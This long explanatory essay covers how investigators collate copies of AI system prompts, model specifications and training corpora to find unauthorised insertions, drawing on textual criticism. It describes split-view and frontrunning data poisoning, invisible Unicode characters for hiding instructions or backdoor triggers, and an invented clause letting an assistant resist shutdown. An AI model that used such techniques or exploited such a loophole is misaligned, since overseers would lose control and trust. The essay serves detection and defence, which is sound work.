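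Publishing prompts has made changes visible at other times. In mid-July 2025 xAI changed Grok's prompt to stop it from searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, and posted the changes on GitHub. Willison could see that the company later added three words, "even when asked", to one of the new instructions. By November 2025 the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the X bot and two other uses, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies.

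The company, now called SpaceXAI, last changed the repository on 18 November 2025, according to its GitHub page in September 2026. It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Unless the company publishes its prompts elsewhere, or has run a new model on instructions that were almost nine months old, the public text no longer matches the deployed one. In spring 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products. Even those are incomplete, since he had found earlier that they left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

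Outsiders can sometimes show that hidden text exists without seeing it. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date, without giving it any instructions, and got the right answer, so something must have supplied the date. It is harder to establish that a published prompt is the one in use, because a company could attach the hash of the public version to its replies while running a different one. An auditor with access to the servers could check which prompt is running.

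A verified prompt would still not explain everything the model does. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control.

### Web pages that change before or after collection

Some datasets contain links to files rather than the files themselves. The curator of an image dataset, for example, may publish a list of links with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years later. Whoever controls an address by then decides what the developer gets. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers could exploit this cheaply by buying expired web domains. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners, who call the technique split-view poisoning, put the usual cost of controlling enough of a dataset at about $1,000.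 For COYO-700M, an image-link dataset, the cost was as little as $60.

The curator can close this gap by publishing a hash of each item along with its address. The downloader then discards whatever doesn't match. This also removes every picture that an honest site has resized or recompressed, because any change to a file changes its hash. The agencies advise curators to download the items again periodically and remove or review any that have changed.

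In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a Wikipedia page just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the edit before volunteers undo it. Wikipedia publishes these snapshots twice a month at known times, and the agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. A hash of the snapshot gives no protection, because it covers the bad edit along with everything else. The agencies recommend visiting pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them before release. Wikipedia also gives investigators the full history of each page, which most websites do not. Edits that appeared shortly before a snapshot and disappeared shortly after it deserve a closer look.

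Many text corpora now avoid the split-view problem by distributing the captured text instead of a list of links. Common Crawl, the non-profit archive behind many of them, stores pages as its crawler received them. Every developer who uses a given capture therefore works from the same text, and hashes can show that it has not changed since. But an ordinary web page has no approved original to compare with the capture. Pages change all the time, often completely, so the size of a change is little help in deciding whether to trust it. The agencies suggest accepting a claim only if it appears on many separate sites. That makes an attack harder, though perhaps not by much where automated comments can reach thousands of pages, as in the scenario that Graf and colleagues studied. For now, the agencies advise developers who cannot check the data properly not to use web-crawled datasets at all.

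### Who can write to the files

All of these safeguards weaken if one account can change both the text and its records. People without write access to a prompt or specification may still be able to tamper with training data or the log. An engineer who runs the data pipeline can alter documents between the download check and training. A contractor who supplies fine-tuning examples can alter them before the developer computes the first hash. The log's administrator may be able to rebuild it. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners tell developers to guard against insiders from the moment data is taken in, and NCSC-NZ advises organisations to establish which suppliers can reach their data.

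Automated agents have write access too. A model that turns a specification into training examples writes part of the corpus, and coding agents can edit the software that assembles a prompt. Each agent needs its own account, because if it works under an employee's account, the log will attribute its edits to the employee. Having one agent review another's edits is risky when both run on the same model, since the reviewer may miss the same mistakes.

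An agent may make a harmful edit because someone told it to, because it read a malicious web page, or without anyone having asked for it. The altered file would look the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart an investigator needs the agent's instructions and a copy of everything it read. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, covers the third case. It counts an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, and one of its ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence.

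A change log does not show a human editor's motive. In February 2025, three months before the South Africa incident, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. (Both heise and the Future of Life Institute later misdated this to February 2024.) xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made a change "they thought would help without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). A perfect log would have recorded the employee's name, the time, the exact words and the lack of approval. The entry would have been identical whether the employee wanted better answers, hoped to please Musk or meant to mislead the public. Babuschkin was describing someone else's thoughts, and his company had a reputation to protect.

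Records can sometimes reveal concealment, such as an editor describing a new exception as a typing correction or resubmitting a rejected change to a different reviewer. An editor with full authority doesn't need to do either. Suppose that editor adds "without good reason" to the rule against resisting shutdown, describes the change accurately and gets a colleague's approval. The hashes will match, the signature will be valid and the log will be complete, whether the editor sincerely believes that an assistant should sometimes resist or wants a loophole to use later. An investigator would have to turn to private messages, interviews and the editor's other changes to find out which, and these may not settle it either.

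## Comparing copies to find where they differ

Investigators have to notice an added clause before they can ask why an editor added it. A mismatched hash shows that a file has changed, but not which words changed. To find them, investigators have to collate, or compare, the surviving copies. Philologists did this by eye for centuries. Software now does most of the aligning, but people still have to choose what to compare and judge the results.

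### From witnesses to a list of variants

The investigator first gathers every copy, including partial and second-hand ones, and records both the date on each copy and the date someone captured it, because the two can conflict. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party running copy of OpenAI's announcements, contains two differently worded notes about the same pair of models. One is dated 17 November 2026 and the other 18 November, but Releasebot first captured the earlier-dated note on 19 November, a day after the other.

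Quotations are also evidence of a document's wording. In October 2025, the Model Spec described "root" rules, which no user or customer can override, as mostly preventing catastrophic risks, "direct physical harm to people", lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command. OpenAI repeated this list almost word for word in a March 2026 post, which suggests that the passage had survived the December update. The post omits "to people", but this is weak evidence that the words had been removed from the Model Spec, since people often shorten what they quote.

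The investigator then chooses one copy as the base text and compares all the others against it. For a specification, the most recent version with a record of approval is a sensible choice. The base is only a convenience, and its wording may not be original.

Next comes alignment. A common method finds the largest number of words that two texts share in the same order. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be that number for the first *i* words of one text and the first *j* words of the other:

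*L*(*i*, *j*) = *L*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + 1 if word *i* of one text matches word *j* of the other

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(*L*(*i*−1, *j*), *L*(*i*, *j*−1)) otherwise

The program sets *L* = 0 where one text has no words yet, fills in a table of the other values, and traces a path back through the table to recover the matching words. The two versions of the invented shutdown rule have 12 and 15 words. The final value is 12, which leaves "without good reason" unmatched in the longer version.

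Many comparison programs match whole lines instead of words. If a file stores each paragraph as one line, such a program marks the entire paragraph as changed, and a reader can easily miss three new words among 150 old ones. If an editor has moved a passage, the program shows a deletion in one place and an addition in another, so somebody has to recognise the passage and compare its old and new versions separately.

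The investigator lists every variant before deciding which ones matter. These are some of the differences between two notes on OpenAI's own page and the copies that Releasebot made:

| Place | OpenAI's page | Releasebot's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Above each note | No text | A one-sentence summary |
| August 2026 note, on principles for teens | "our ChatGPT for Teens blog post" | "our blog post" |
| July 2026 note, on who is excluded | "logged-out users" | "logged-out use" |

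The investigator sorts the variants into spelling, layout and meaning only after this step. "Logged-out use" looks like a slip and can go with the spelling variants. "Our blog post" is less specific about where to look, so it affects the meaning slightly. The summaries are entirely Releasebot's additions, but they appear directly above OpenAI's words, so a hurried reader could mistake them for OpenAI's own, much as a copyist could mistake a note in the margin for part of the text.

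A change of layout or vocabulary can also affect the meaning. In OpenAI's Model Spec, a label under a section's heading gives the section's level of authority. Replacing the label "Root" with "User" would let users override the section, even if every sentence in it stayed the same. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the top level from "Platform" to "Root". A collation would show "Root" replacing "Platform" throughout the document, but OpenAI also ranked the renamed level above "System", which had previously been its equal.

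An investigator should treat someone else's classification of changes as provisional. For example, the commercial tracker ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change in August to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's safety, and classed it as formatting with no change of substance. An investigator can use that label to decide what to read last, but should still compare the versions.

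### Comparing raw bytes before cleaning

Collation software often cleans the texts before aligning them. It may convert everything to lower case, even out the spaces and replace unusual characters with ordinary ones. Without this step, the list of differences can be mostly trivial. But cleaning can also hide a change made using only characters that it removes.

A computer stores text as bytes, usually written as pairs of digits and letters. Two characters that look the same can have different bytes:

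| Character | On screen | Bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding | Possible effect of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin a | a | 61 | None |
| Cyrillic a | Looks like a Latin a | D0 B0 | Becomes a Latin a |
| Zero-width space | Invisible | E2 80 8B | Disappears |
| Superscript 2 | Small raised 2 | C2 B2 | Becomes an ordinary 2 |

The change in the last row can alter a fact, because 10² becomes 102. A widely used conversion called NFKC makes this change but leaves the Cyrillic letter alone. To replace that letter, a program needs a separate table of look-alikes. Investigators therefore need to know exactly which cleaning program processed the text.

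A reader cannot see a zero-width space inside the word "shutdown", but it may change the tokens the model receives. An attacker could use the altered word as a backdoor trigger. Unicode, the standard list of characters, also includes invisible "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters and punctuation. Somebody could write an instruction in these characters and paste it into a system prompt. A reviewer would not see it, and comparing copies would miss it if the invisible characters had been removed first, but the model might still receive it.

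Most differences between raw files are harmless. For example, "é" can be one character (C3 A9) or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent (65 CC 81), and different operating systems end lines in different ways. It therefore helps to compare the files twice, first as raw bytes and then after cleaning, and to look at the differences that appear only in the first comparison. If every line ending has changed, a program probably converted the file, but a single Cyrillic letter in an English specification is much harder to explain.

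The developer's pipeline may have removed the hidden characters before training, in which case the model never saw them. To find out, the investigator has to compare the original file with the text the model read. Philologists consult a manuscript, or a photograph of one, rather than an edition with modernised spelling for a similar reason.

### OpenAI's Model Spec in August 2026

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 18 August 2026. Anyone comparing the new version with its predecessor first has to establish which version that is. OpenAI's release notes list the previous update under 18 December 2025, but they may not cover every version. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, OpenAI said it would no longer write a blog post for each update and planned to publish new versions regularly in a GitHub repository. An investigator should check the repository for any version published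 between the December and August updates.

The August note can then serve as a list of predictions about what the comparison will find:

| Change that OpenAI announced | What to expect in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Clearer principles on relational interactions for teens | Edits to the principles for users under 18 |
| Clarified handling of false or unsupported premises | Edits to rules or examples in which the user is mistaken |
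| Removal of outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models | Deletions |
| A new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits" | A block of new text under that title |
| "A few other small changes and copy edits" | Anything else |

Older documents make some of these predictions more precise. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced the under-18 principles in December, so the previous version should already contain them, and any changes to them should be revisions. OpenAI's March 2026 post gave an example of guidance that newer models no longer need. The section "Be clear and direct" had advised earlier models to show their work before answering difficult calculations. That advice is a likely deletion. If the comparison found new words in the same passage, the announced removal would not explain them.

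The new section needs a full reading because OpenAI announced its title but not its wording. Readers could mistake an unapproved sentence in it for part of the announced change.

OpenAI does not say how many changes the last row covers or where they are, so an investigator can find out only by comparing the two texts. The vague description is not suspicious in itself, because OpenAI used similar wording in its October and December 2025 notes and dozens of people have contributed text to the document. For each change that the first four rows do not explain, the investigator can ask the company who proposed it and who approved it. OpenAI's public changelog for the Model Spec may answer some of these questions.

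### Checking the October 2026 update against its changelog

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), makes this kind of comparison for the next version, dated 29 October 2026, which was a much larger update. As OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains, the company reorganised the document around five values. It also began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", which alone would produce differences throughout the text. An investigator can make the same replacement in a copy of the older version and compare again to see the remaining differences more easily.

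Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level. The changelog records the move, but in the shorter release note, which Releasebot copied, OpenAI announced only that it had revised its guidance on side effects. Someone who checked the comparison against the note alone might have accepted the new label as part of that revision without realising that users could now override the rule. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although he reports that a Claude Opus model rated it unimportant in practice, given what users could already do.

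The same release note describes the removal of "most detailed style guidance". The removed material included the sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. An announced deletion can therefore still surprise people who have read only the announcement.

OpenAI's list of risks shows how reorganising a text makes its versions harder to align. In October 2025, OpenAI divided the risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, and gave malicious instructions hidden in a website as an example of misaligned goals. In the new version, manipulation by third parties has its own category. A program may report this change as unrelated deletions and additions, although some of the material has only moved. Mowshowitz reordered the new list for his post, so the post cannot be used to determine the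 order in OpenAI's text.

He also doesn't give a date for the older version he used. If it came from before August, some of the differences he found could be among the small changes made that month. For this reason, anyone who publishes a collation should name the base text.

One new root-level rule requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise". The rule and its exception first appeared in the same published version, so a comparison of published versions shows them as a single addition. Only the internal drafts could show whether the exception was in the first draft.

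### Public histories of Claude's prompts and constitution

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat products on a single long page. For *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, Willison (2026) had a coding agent split that page into separate files for each model and model family. The agent stored successive versions in git, which most software developers use to track changes. Anyone can list the revisions, compare two of them, or find which revision last changed a particular line. Willison used the collection to write detailed notes on how the prompt changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

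Willison calls the dates on these revisions "fake" because the agent assigned them after the fact. The dates can help an investigator find the first published prompt with a given sentence, but they don't show who at Anthropic wrote the sentence or when. Git's "blame" command, which traces a line's origin, will only lead back to Willison's import.

A group called Anima runs claude-soul.watch, a public archive of Claude's constitution. It holds the full text of each published version, the differences between versions, and summaries of the changes by Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained on an early version of the document. The summaries are a convenient index, but a model might leave out a three-word exception or describe it as a clarification, so an investigator should read the actual differences.

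Archives of this kind can miss a change that somebody reverses before the next capture. For one of OpenAI's safety pages, ConductAtlas lists an old version from 2 June 2026 and a new one from 19 August, each with a 64-character fingerprint. From these two captures alone, an investigator can tell only that the page changed at some point in those eleven weeks. To narrow that down, the investigator would need a record of every time ConductAtlas checked the page, including checks that found no change.

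### Near-duplicates in a training corpus

A model specification has only a few copies, most of them labelled with a title and a date, but a web corpus can contain hundreds of copies of one news article on different sites, with nothing to connect them. Developers already search for such copies because repeated text wastes computing power and makes a model more likely to memorise it. They use software called a deduplicator, which groups nearly identical pages and keeps one from each group.

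A common method breaks each page into overlapping sequences of words. With sequences of five words, "the assistant must not resist shutdown" gives two: "the assistant must not resist" and "assistant must not resist shutdown". The software then compares the sets of distinct sequences, *A* and *B*, from two pages:

similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of sequences that appear on both, divided by the number that appear on at least one.

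Suppose somebody adds one word to the middle of a 500-word page on which no five-word sequence repeats. The original page has 496 of these sequences. The added word breaks the four that spanned the insertion point, leaving 492 shared by both pages, and creates five new ones that contain it. Together the two pages have 492 + 4 + 5 = 501 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 492/501, or about 0.98.

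More generally, if somebody adds *k* new words together in the middle of an *n*-word text, and the sequences are *w* words long:

similarity = (*n* − 2*w* + 2) / (*n* + *k*)

By this formula, the two versions of the invented shutdown rule have a similarity of only 4/15, or 0.27, when they are compared on their own. Inside a 30,000-word specification, the same three words leave the similarity above 0.999. A high score for a whole document is therefore weak evidence that none of its rules has changed.

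Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so deduplicators use a shortcut called MinHash. The software applies a hash function to every sequence on a page and keeps only the smallest result. Each distinct sequence across two pages is equally likely to give the smallest result, and the pages' results match if both pages contain that sequence. In the example, the probability of a match is 492/501, the same as the pages' similarity. The software can repeat the process with different hash functions and estimate how similar two pages are from how often their results match, without comparing their full text.

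The developers of FineWeb, an open web corpus released in 2024, used five-word sequences and 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. They treated two pages as duplicates if all eight results matched in at least one group. For pages with similarity *s*, the probability of this is:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

Two versions with a similarity of 0.75 have about a 77% chance of matching. The page with one added word has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing to match the original. Even inserting a 156-word paragraph into the 500-word page would leave the similarity at 0.75, so the two versions would usually still match.

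The deduplicator then keeps one page and discards the other. The similarity score is the same in both directions, so it gives no reason to prefer either page. The choice may depend on something arbitrary, such as file order. If one of ten copies has an added "not" and the software chooses at random, the altered copy survives one time in ten. When it does, the corpus contains no sign that the other nine copies lacked the word.

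An investigator would need those nine copies for comparison. A developer could keep each discarded page's address, capture date and hash, along with the words that differ from the page it kept. It wouldn't have to train on the discarded pages or store them in full, and a record of a one-word difference takes up very little space. If the developer kept only the address and date, a web archive may still have the page. FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl separately, so versions of a page from different months can also remain in the corpus.

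Developers could use the same software to look for insertions. It would group near-duplicates, compare the pages in each group, and report groups whose members differ by only a few words. Most of the differences would be in dates, view counts and advertisements. Developers could shorten the list by prioritizing differences that involve "not", "unless", numbers, names or links, but they might then miss an insertion that used none of these. The search cannot find a planted page that resembles no other page. It would probably miss the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, since each ended in a different string of random tokens.

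### The Linux kernel in 2003

In November 2003, a routine comparison exposed an attempt to insert a backdoor into Linux, in the older sense of a hidden way to gain control of a computer. The developers of the kernel, the core of the operating system, kept the official code in a system called BitKeeper. Some programmers objected to BitKeeper's licence, so the company behind it, BitMover, also provided a public copy in an older system called CVS. Changes passed only from BitKeeper to CVS.

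On 5 November, BitMover's founder, Larry McVoy, told the kernel developers' mailing list that somebody had changed the CVS copy directly. In his account, BitMover converted the code on its own machines, transferred the files to the public server and then checked them. The check flagged one file, whose CVS version had two lines of code that were not in BitKeeper.

The lines looked like an ordinary test that rejected an invalid request, but they contained `current->uid = 0` where a comparison would have used `current->uid == 0`. In the C programming language, `==` compares two values, while `=` assigns a value. The added code therefore made the program belong to user 0, the administrator with full control of the machine, instead of checking whether it already did. The assignment also produced a zero, which C treats as "false", so the error message never appeared.

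Someone reading the file by itself could easily have overlooked the missing equals sign or taken it for a typo. The check flagged the file without anyone having to understand the code. The developers knew at once which version was wrong, because every legitimate change reached CVS through BitKeeper. The official code was never affected, and nobody has publicly identified the person responsible.

### When every copy agrees

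If the intruder had changed the BitKeeper version instead, BitMover's software would have copied the two lines into CVS and the files would have matched. Comparing copies cannot find an insertion when every surviving copy descends from the altered one, however many copies there are. If a model generated ten thousand training documents from one altered specification, they might all apply the same false rule, and comparing them would show only that they agree. The investigator needs text from before the change, such as a backup, an emailed draft or a quotation.

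Comparing two copies rarely shows, on its own, which wording is original. For example, OpenAI's page for its August note includes the words "ChatGPT for Teens", but Releasebot's copy doesn't. Releasebot first detected the note on 18 August, the day OpenAI published it. OpenAI may have added the words later, or Releasebot may have dropped them when it copied the note. Either change would produce the same entry in the list of variants.

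## Working out which copy was changed and where the change began

To find where an added clause began, an investigator has to work out how the copies are related. Philologists draw these relationships as a stemma, a family tree showing which copies of a text descend from which. Hoenen (2025), in *LLM-Mining Pre-Stemmatological Philological Literature*, traces the first printed stemma to an 1827 edition of old Swedish laws, whose editors probably got the idea from the family trees of Nordic nobles.

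### Descent from shared errors

The usual method groups copies by their shared errors. An error here is any departure from the original, even a deliberate one, and a shared error is one that appears in several copies and is unlikely to have arisen independently in each. The method is named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German classicist, although many scholars contributed to it. Paul Maas set it out as a system in 1927.

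Paolo Chiesa explains the reasoning in the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020). Two copyists who both transcribe a sentence correctly will agree whether or not they worked from the same manuscript, so their agreement is no evidence that they did. If both made the same peculiar mistake, they probably copied it from a common source.

Chiesa's example is Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts, S, V and L:

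- S has "ac talibus" ("and so illustrious"), while V and L have "actibus", which makes no sense there. Somebody dropped two letters, and V and L inherited the mistake from a source they share.
- V and L also have "nimium" ("a lot") where Seneca wrote "mimum" ("mime"). Any copyist might replace a rare word with a common one that looks like it, so this agreement alone would prove nothing.
- All three have "fama" or "famam" ("fame") where Seneca wrote "Fabam", part of the name of a vulgar stage show. They must all descend from a copy that already had the mistake. Editors could correct it only because they knew the Roman idiom.

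A shared error is therefore useful if it is unlikely to happen twice and hard for a later copyist to correct. Maas named these indicative errors after index fossils, which geologists use to identify periods of the earth's history, according to the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing's *error (indicative)*. A conjunctive error groups copies together, as the University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* explains. A separative error shows that one copy does not descend from another. If copy A contains an error that copy B's copyist could not have corrected by guesswork, and B lacks that error, B does not descend from A.

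### Four copies of one rule

Suppose that the invented shutdown rule has a second sentence:

> The assistant must not resist an operator's decision to shut it down. It must keep its log for 48 hours.

Four copies survive. Each has lost a different line from the rule's heading:

| Copy | Exception | Log kept for | Missing from the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 48 hours | Rule number |
| B | None | 48 hours | Approval date |
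| C | "without good reason" | 84 hours | Owner |
| D | "without good reason" | 84 hours | Status |

Other parts of the document give the period as two days, so "84" is a typing error. Two people are unlikely to have swapped the digits independently, and C and D probably took the error from a common source. That source is not C, because D still has the owner's name, which nobody could have guessed. For the same kind of reason, it is not D either. It must be a lost copy, here called X:

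```
           Original
         /    |     \
        A     B      X (lost)
                    / \
                   C   D
```

Both copies of X have the exception, so X presumably had it too. If A and B descend independently from the original, either somebody added the exception once, between the original and X, or the original had it and two people separately removed the same three words. The first is much more likely. The investigator should therefore look for whoever made X or made any lost copy between the original and X.

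This argument depends on the typing error, because an investigator who grouped C and D by the exception alone would be assuming that the exception was added, which is what the investigator is trying to determine. The number of copies doesn't matter. If fifty more people copied D, 52 copies would have the exception and two would not, but all 52 would still descend from X.

The argument also depends on A and B being independent, which the investigator cannot establish from their wording. They agree only where they are correct, and they would do so even if both came from a second lost copy. A single deletion in that copy would then explain the evidence as well as a single addition in X. The investigator would need other evidence, such as a log showing that somebody exported A and B separately from the master file.

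Editors of historical texts also have to work out which copy was changed. Three manuscripts of Thegan's ninth-century life of the emperor Louis the Pious contain two passages that the others lack. The modern editor judged the passages authentic and concluded that the other branch had left them out. Jurczak (2026) points out in *Testing stemmata against the evidence* that, on this reading, the three manuscripts share only original wording, which does not show that they form a family. If the editor had judged the passages to be additions, they would have been evidence that the three manuscripts descend from a single copy in which the passages were added.

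### When a copy has two sources

Contamination is the mixing of readings from several source copies in one witness. Suppose the person making B also has D open and pastes in its exception, but keeps "48 hours". Now only A lacks the exception. Two of the three branches contain it, so an investigator who follows the majority will conclude that the original had it and A lost it. An investigator who still suspects an addition will infer a common source for B, C and D that never existed, and so place the change too early.

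Contamination sometimes leaves contradictions. Two groups of copies, each defined by a shared departure from the original, can fit on one family tree only if they have no members in common or one contains the other. If A and B also shared an error, the groups AB and BCD would overlap without either containing the other, and the investigator would know that something was wrong. But here the group with "84 hours" (C and D) falls within the group with the exception (B, C and D), so the evidence fits a tree perfectly even though that tree is wrong.

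Borrowing from a second source is hardest to detect when the copyist is careful. Chiesa describes a copyist who corrects each source from the other and produces a text with so few errors that an editor may mistake it for the best copy. Maas warned that "no specific [remedy] has yet been discovered against contamination". Chiesa is less pessimistic and treats a second source as one more historical possibility to investigate. For B, the investigator could check the edit history or look for less attractive wording that also came from D.

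### Which wording is older

Where the stemma cannot decide, editors have traditionally used three guides to the direction of a change:

- **Prefer the shorter reading**, on the assumption that copyists added more than they left out.
- **Prefer the harder reading**, because copyists tended to replace difficult wording with something easier.
- **Prefer the reading that explains the others.** "Ac talibus" can easily turn into "actibus" through the loss of two letters, but the reverse would need a lucky correction.

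The evidence is against the first guide, which is to prefer the shorter reading. Royse (2010) studied the six most extensive early New Testament papyri using singular readings, which occur in only one manuscript and so probably began with its scribe. The scribes generally left words out more often than they added them. Wilson's *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts* (2011) gives the ratio of additions to omissions as 29 to 71. According to Logos' *A Fresh Approach to New Testament Scribal Habits*, Royse proposed the opposite rule, to prefer the longer reading.

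Wilson then examined 4,200 singular readings from 33 chapters of the New Testament. Scribes of every period omitted more than they added, although the tendency was weaker in later manuscripts. Defenders of the traditional rule reply that Johann Jakob Griesbach, the eighteenth-century editor who formulated it, had made exceptions for small omissions and for skips between similar words. Wilson answers that brief omissions make up so much of what scribes did that these exceptions leave the rule few cases to cover. He also found very little support for preferring the harder reading.

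These counts are limited because the manuscripts that Royse's scribes copied from are lost, and he had to reconstruct their text. Counting only singular readings, which appear in just one manuscript, also leaves out any addition that spread to other copies. Scribes might omit words more often than they added them, while readers kept more of the additions.

Even at face value, a ratio of 71 to 29 gives odds of only about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the longer wording. Those odds apply to people copying by hand, and software doesn't drop words from tiredness as they do. If a language model rewrites a specification during data generation, the developer has the source text, which Royse did not, and can test the model by giving it a thousand known passages and counting what it adds and omits.

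The third guide works well for accidental changes but much less well for deliberate ones. An editor might have added "without good reason" because the absolute shutdown rule seemed too strict, or deleted it because it seemed to create a loophole.

### The Comma Johanneum

The best-known suspected interpolation in the New Testament is the Comma Johanneum, in the first letter of John (5:7–8). In the King James translation, it names three witnesses in heaven, "the Father, the Word, and the Holy Ghost", and adds that "these three are one". Without it, the passage mentions only the spirit, the water and the blood. The extra words give the New Testament an unusually direct statement of the doctrine of the Trinity.

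Ten Greek manuscripts contain some form of it, while about 500 do not. Elijah Hixson examined all ten for Evangelical Textual Criticism (2020). The numbers below are standard catalogue numbers:

| Manuscript | Date of the manuscript | Date of the added words | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 629 | 1362–63 | Same | Has Latin and Greek side by side |
| 61 | About 1495–1521 | Same | Copied from 326, which lacks the words |
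| 429 | 14th century | After 1522, in the margin | Matches a printed edition exactly |
| 918 | Probably 1573–78 | Same | Matches the same edition |
| 2473 | 1634 | Same | Text follows a printed edition |
| 2318 | 18th century | Same | Text follows a printed edition |
| 177 | 11th century | About 1785, in the margin | Handwriting matches a dated note by a Munich priest |
| 221 | 10th century | Probably after 1854, in the margin | A catalogue of 1854 records that the verse is missing |
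| 88 | 12th century | Later, in the margin | Only one ligature (joined letters), where a Greek scribe before the age of printing would probably have used more |
| 636 | 15th century | Apparently later, in the margin | In a different hand |

The oldest of these manuscripts probably has the newest addition. An investigator who dated the manuscripts rather than the words added to them would have dated the Comma's first appearance in Greek four centuries too early. The catalogue entry for 221 also shows that it is useful to record when a passage is absent.

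The other languages suggest that the words came from Latin. The encyclopaedia article *Comma Johanneum* reports that no Syriac, Coptic or Ethiopian manuscripts have them. In Old Latin, they appear in a manuscript from the sixth or seventh century and a collection of quotations from the eighth or ninth. The earliest generally accepted quotation is in a Latin treatise written in Spain around 380.

The Greek wording fits a Latin origin. Latin has no word for "the", and manuscripts 629 and 61 leave it out before "Father", "Word" and "Holy Spirit", where Greek would normally have it. The copyist of 61 also changed other passages to match the Latin Bible. Erasmus relied on 61 when he added the Comma to the third edition of his printed Greek New Testament in 1522, and other people then copied the words from print back into manuscripts. The same words therefore entered Greek copies from outside several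 times, which is contamination on a large scale. The ten manuscripts are not ten independent witnesses, nor do they form one family.

Defenders of the Comma argue from grammar. In the shorter Greek text, "three that bear witness" is masculine, although "spirit", "water" and "blood" are all neuter. They say the masculine makes sense only after a verse about the Father and the Word. But the author may have used it for another reason, such as treating the three witnesses as persons, and the argument doesn't explain how the Comma, if original, disappeared from hundreds of Greek manuscripts and from the translations.

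### Bédier's complaint

An editor can follow two branches of a stemma against a third, but has to choose when there are only two branches and they disagree. In 1928 the French medievalist Joseph Bédier noticed that 105 of the 110 stemmata he had collected from editions of French texts divided in two at the top. He suspected that the editors, perhaps unconsciously, had kept merging branches until only two were left, which freed them to choose the readings they liked.

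One reply is that the loss of manuscripts produces two-branched trees by itself. In *On the Transmission of Texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) simulated copying and loss, using 10,000 imaginary originals for each combination of rates. At each step, every manuscript had some chance of being copied and some chance of being lost. They then drew the stemma that a philologist who made no mistakes would construct from the surviving manuscripts. With rates that matched what survives of medieval French tales of chivalry, 60% to 64% of the stemmata had two branches at the top.

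Real editors had drawn two branches in 77% of 117 stemmata, with an uncertainty range of 65% to 86%. Camps and colleagues consider the controversy settled, but the loss of manuscripts explains most of this pattern and perhaps not all of it. Jurczak offers a further explanation. If three people copy the same manuscript independently, two of them will eventually make the same mistake by chance. A method that accepts every group with any support will then pair those two and turn a three-way division into a two-way one. This is more likely in longer texts. The remedy is to require more shared errors than chance would produce before grouping copies together.

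Jurczak also checked fourteen editions from a large German series against the variants their editors had printed. The variants supported the top division of the stemma in four editions, contradicted it in four and left it undecided in six. Someone investigating an AI document should also be wary of the top division, since judging whether a clause was in the original often depends on it.

### Trees built by computer

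Nobody can check most stemmata (family trees of copied texts), because the true history is lost. Teemu Roos, Tuomas Heikkilä and their colleagues therefore made a set of copies whose history they knew. According to the University of Helsinki, the organisers and 17 volunteers copied an old Finnish text about the death of Bishop Henry with pencil and paper. The organisers left some copies out of the dataset to simulate lost manuscripts, and challenged others to reconstruct the family tree. Roos and Heikkilä published a comparison of methods in 2009.

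The score for a tree's shape uses every set of three copies, X, Y and Z. It checks whether X or Y is closer to Z in the true tree, and whether the reconstructed tree agrees. A perfect tree scores 100%, but a graph with no connections at all gets slightly more than 50%. Jurczak reran the main methods on 37 copies with 1,208 places of variation:

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour joining | Groups copies by overall similarity | 67.9% |
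| Parsimony | Finds the tree that needs the fewest changes | 81.7% |
| Exact compatibility | Finds the best-supported groups that fit on one tree | 79.1–82.3% |
| Semstem | Uses a statistical model designed for texts | 81.1–83.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | A language model reads the variants and proposes groups | 83.3% on average in three runs |

Exact compatibility is Jurczak's own method. Each place of variation proposes groups of copies that share a reading. The weight *w* of a group *g* is the number of places that propose it, and *y* is 1 if the program keeps the group and 0 if it does not:

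maximise Σ *w*(*g*) *y*(*g*), with *y*(*g*) + *y*(*h*) ≤ 1 whenever groups *g* and *h* cannot fit on the same tree

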